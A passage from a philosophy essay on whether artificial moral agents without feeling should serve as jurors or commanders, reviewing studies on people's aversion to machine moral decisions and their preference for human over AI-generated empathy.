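Some philosophers, including Shelly Kagan and Gwen Bradford, don't think that moral status requires consciousness. Kantians may also hold that any moral agent must be a moral patient. If they are right, Semler could no longer rely on the first asymmetry. An unjust conviction might then wrong an artificial juror, so it could stand in the defendant's place in a more meaningful sense. Excluding it from a jury might also wrong it.

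An artificial commander with rights would still feel nothing about Eleanor, so the affective asymmetry would remain. Semler points out that people who reject her view of moral status can accept this asymmetry as a reason to prefer a human. But they would have to weigh it against the artificial commander's own claim to fair treatment, as they do with the juror who has a brain injury.

The agent might also be conscious. According to *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status, and these include conscious experiences such as pain. An artificial agent with the same mind and social life as a human would therefore have the same moral status, whatever it was made of. Semler can accept this, since she claims to object only to a lack of experience. If the agent grieved for Eleanor as a human commander would, her argument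 would give no reason to prefer the human.

However, an agent could be conscious without being able to grieve. It would count as conscious under the new wording of Indifference but lack what Eleanor's case seems to call for. So the new wording avoids speciesism but is somewhat less accurate, since half of Semler's argument concerns felt emotion in particular.

She also stipulates that people know the agent isn't conscious. In practice they may have no way to tell. Excluding the agent could then wrong it, while including it could give Eleanor a commander who feels nothing.

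### Experiments on moral decisions by machines

Semler's argument makes claims about what matters to people, though it doesn't depend on what most of them want. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), ran some of the first studies of this. They asked online participants in the United States and Canada to rate, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to make various life-and-death decisions.

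In every case, participants preferred the human. For decisions about collisions on the road, a human driver scored 4.33 and a computer program 2.80. For parole, a committee scored 3.42 and a supercomputer 1.80. Participants preferred the human even when the decision turned out well. In one story, a doctor or a computer decides to give an injured child an operation that may cure his paralysis but has a 5 percent chance of killing him. When the operation succeeded, the doctor scored 3.43 and the computer 2.71.

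Bigman and Gray also asked participants to rate how well each decision-maker could think and feel, and tested whether these ratings could explain the preference. In the parole study and several others, both seemed to contribute. But in the study with the successful operation, which didn't describe either decision-maker's emotions, only perceived ability to think had a clear effect. This result makes it harder to use the research to support Semler, because her artificial agent thinks as well as a human.

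The researchers then tried to change how much feeling participants attributed to the medical computer. Some participants heard it say in a flat voice that it had no emotions, and others heard it say in an expressive voice that it did. The second group credited the computer with somewhat more feeling (1.95 out of 5, compared with 1.14) but found its decision hardly more acceptable (2.43, compared with 2.29). The researchers suspect that some participants found an emotional computer creepy, which could have cancelled out any benefit. Since even the expressive computer scored below 2 for feeling, the study can't show how people would react to a machine they believed could feel.

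Accuracy made a bigger difference, at least when participants could compare the doctor with the computer. When both had a 75 percent success rate, 7 percent of participants chose the computer, but 72 percent chose it when its rate was 95 percent. When each participant read about only one of the two, a higher success rate made no clear difference. In another study, 64 of 100 participants wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 4 wanted the computer to decide alone.

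These participants were imagining the machines of 2018, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot. Bigman and Gray also didn't test decisions with no moral stakes, so they can't say whether the aversion is specific to morality.

### Experiments on empathy

Newer research comes closer to testing whether people care if the writer can feel, because it can keep the words the same and change only who people think wrote them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies of this kind, with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional experience and received a sympathetic reply. An AI system wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written theirs.

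Participants found the same kind of reply more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written it, and it left them feeling better. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care. If participants suspected that a supposedly human writer had used AI, they rated the reply lower. This fits Semler's claim that people want affective empathy from one another, not only an accurate understanding of how they feel.

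The effect is modest. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of the studies with a different AI model and kept data from 272 of the 348 people she recruited. Both groups rated the replies above 8 out of 10 for empathy on average, and the replies presented as human scored less than a point higher. The difference was clear for sharing feelings and for caring, but for understanding it was small enough to be due to chance.

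When participants don't know the source, they often rate AI answers as more empathetic than human ones. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* describes a 2024 study by Armbruster and colleagues in which 64 patients rated answers to 100 real medical questions. They gave ChatGPT 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and expert physicians 2.70. So a patient who wants to feel cared for may get more comfort from a chatbot, which feels nothing as far as anyone knows, than from a tired doctor who does feel something.

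*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, reports that people often rate AI's words as more empathic but still prefer a human. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports the same pattern. According to the magazine Nautilus, 40 percent of participants in one experiment were willing to wait up to two years for a human's reply. A reply that late would do little to comfort someone about a bad week at work, so perhaps they mainly wanted another person to know what had happened.

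Some evidence conflicts with this. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites a study in which people who received accurately labelled replies felt equally heard by AI and by humans. The AI's replies were better, which apparently offset the effect of the label. The paper also cites research in which people benefited from a 25-minute conversation about their feelings whether or not they believed they were talking to an AI.

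### Whether these preferences justify a restriction

People may prefer human empathy for reasons other than feeling. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that people can judge from a human's sympathetic reply how close the writer is to them and whether they can count on the writer later. They can learn much less from a reply that anyone can generate in a second. In *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, Perry (2026) reports experiments in which people's belief that someone had made an effort strongly predicted how much empathy and trust they felt.

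If people value feeling because it signals commitment, an artificial moral agent could provide some of what they want. It could promise to visit a sick man every Thursday and keep the promise for years, though he might not take this as a sign of commitment unless the agent had to give up something it wanted. Researchers could test whether feeling also matters separately by asking people to compare a friend who sobs at their news and never calls again with one who feels little but visits every week.

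The experiments on empathy also differ from Semler's argument in that they are about comfort rather than decisions. Someone who wants a human to comfort her after a diagnosis may still want the most accurate system to choose her treatment, as most of Bigman and Gray's participants did when they compared success rates. A hospital could meet both wishes by using that system to choose the treatment and having a nurse sit with her.

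When people can choose for themselves, their preferences support offering a choice rather than imposing a ban. A patient who wants a human doctor should be able to ask for one, but her wish is no reason to deny an artificial doctor to someone else, who might otherwise wait months for an appointment. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, including the empathy critic Paul Bloom, argues that AI's expressions of empathy could improve people's lives without the biases of human empathy, though it acknowledges serious pitfalls.

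Some preferences deserve little weight. Hospitals shouldn't reassign a nurse to satisfy a patient who dislikes her accent, partly because this would wrong the nurse. If Semler is right about moral status, turning away an artificial nurse wouldn't wrong anyone, so a hospital could accommodate a similar prejudice against machines. But the prejudice would count only as a taste, which even a small improvement in other patients' care could outweigh.

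Eleanor can't choose her commander, and a defendant usually can't choose what kind of jury he gets, so someone else has to set the rule. An army could survey its soldiers to find out whether they would trust an artificial commander, which matters if they have to follow its orders. But surveying defendants wouldn't settle who should sit on a jury, because even if most said they preferred artificial jurors in the hope of more acquittals, citizens would still have the same reason to want people who live under the law to apply it.
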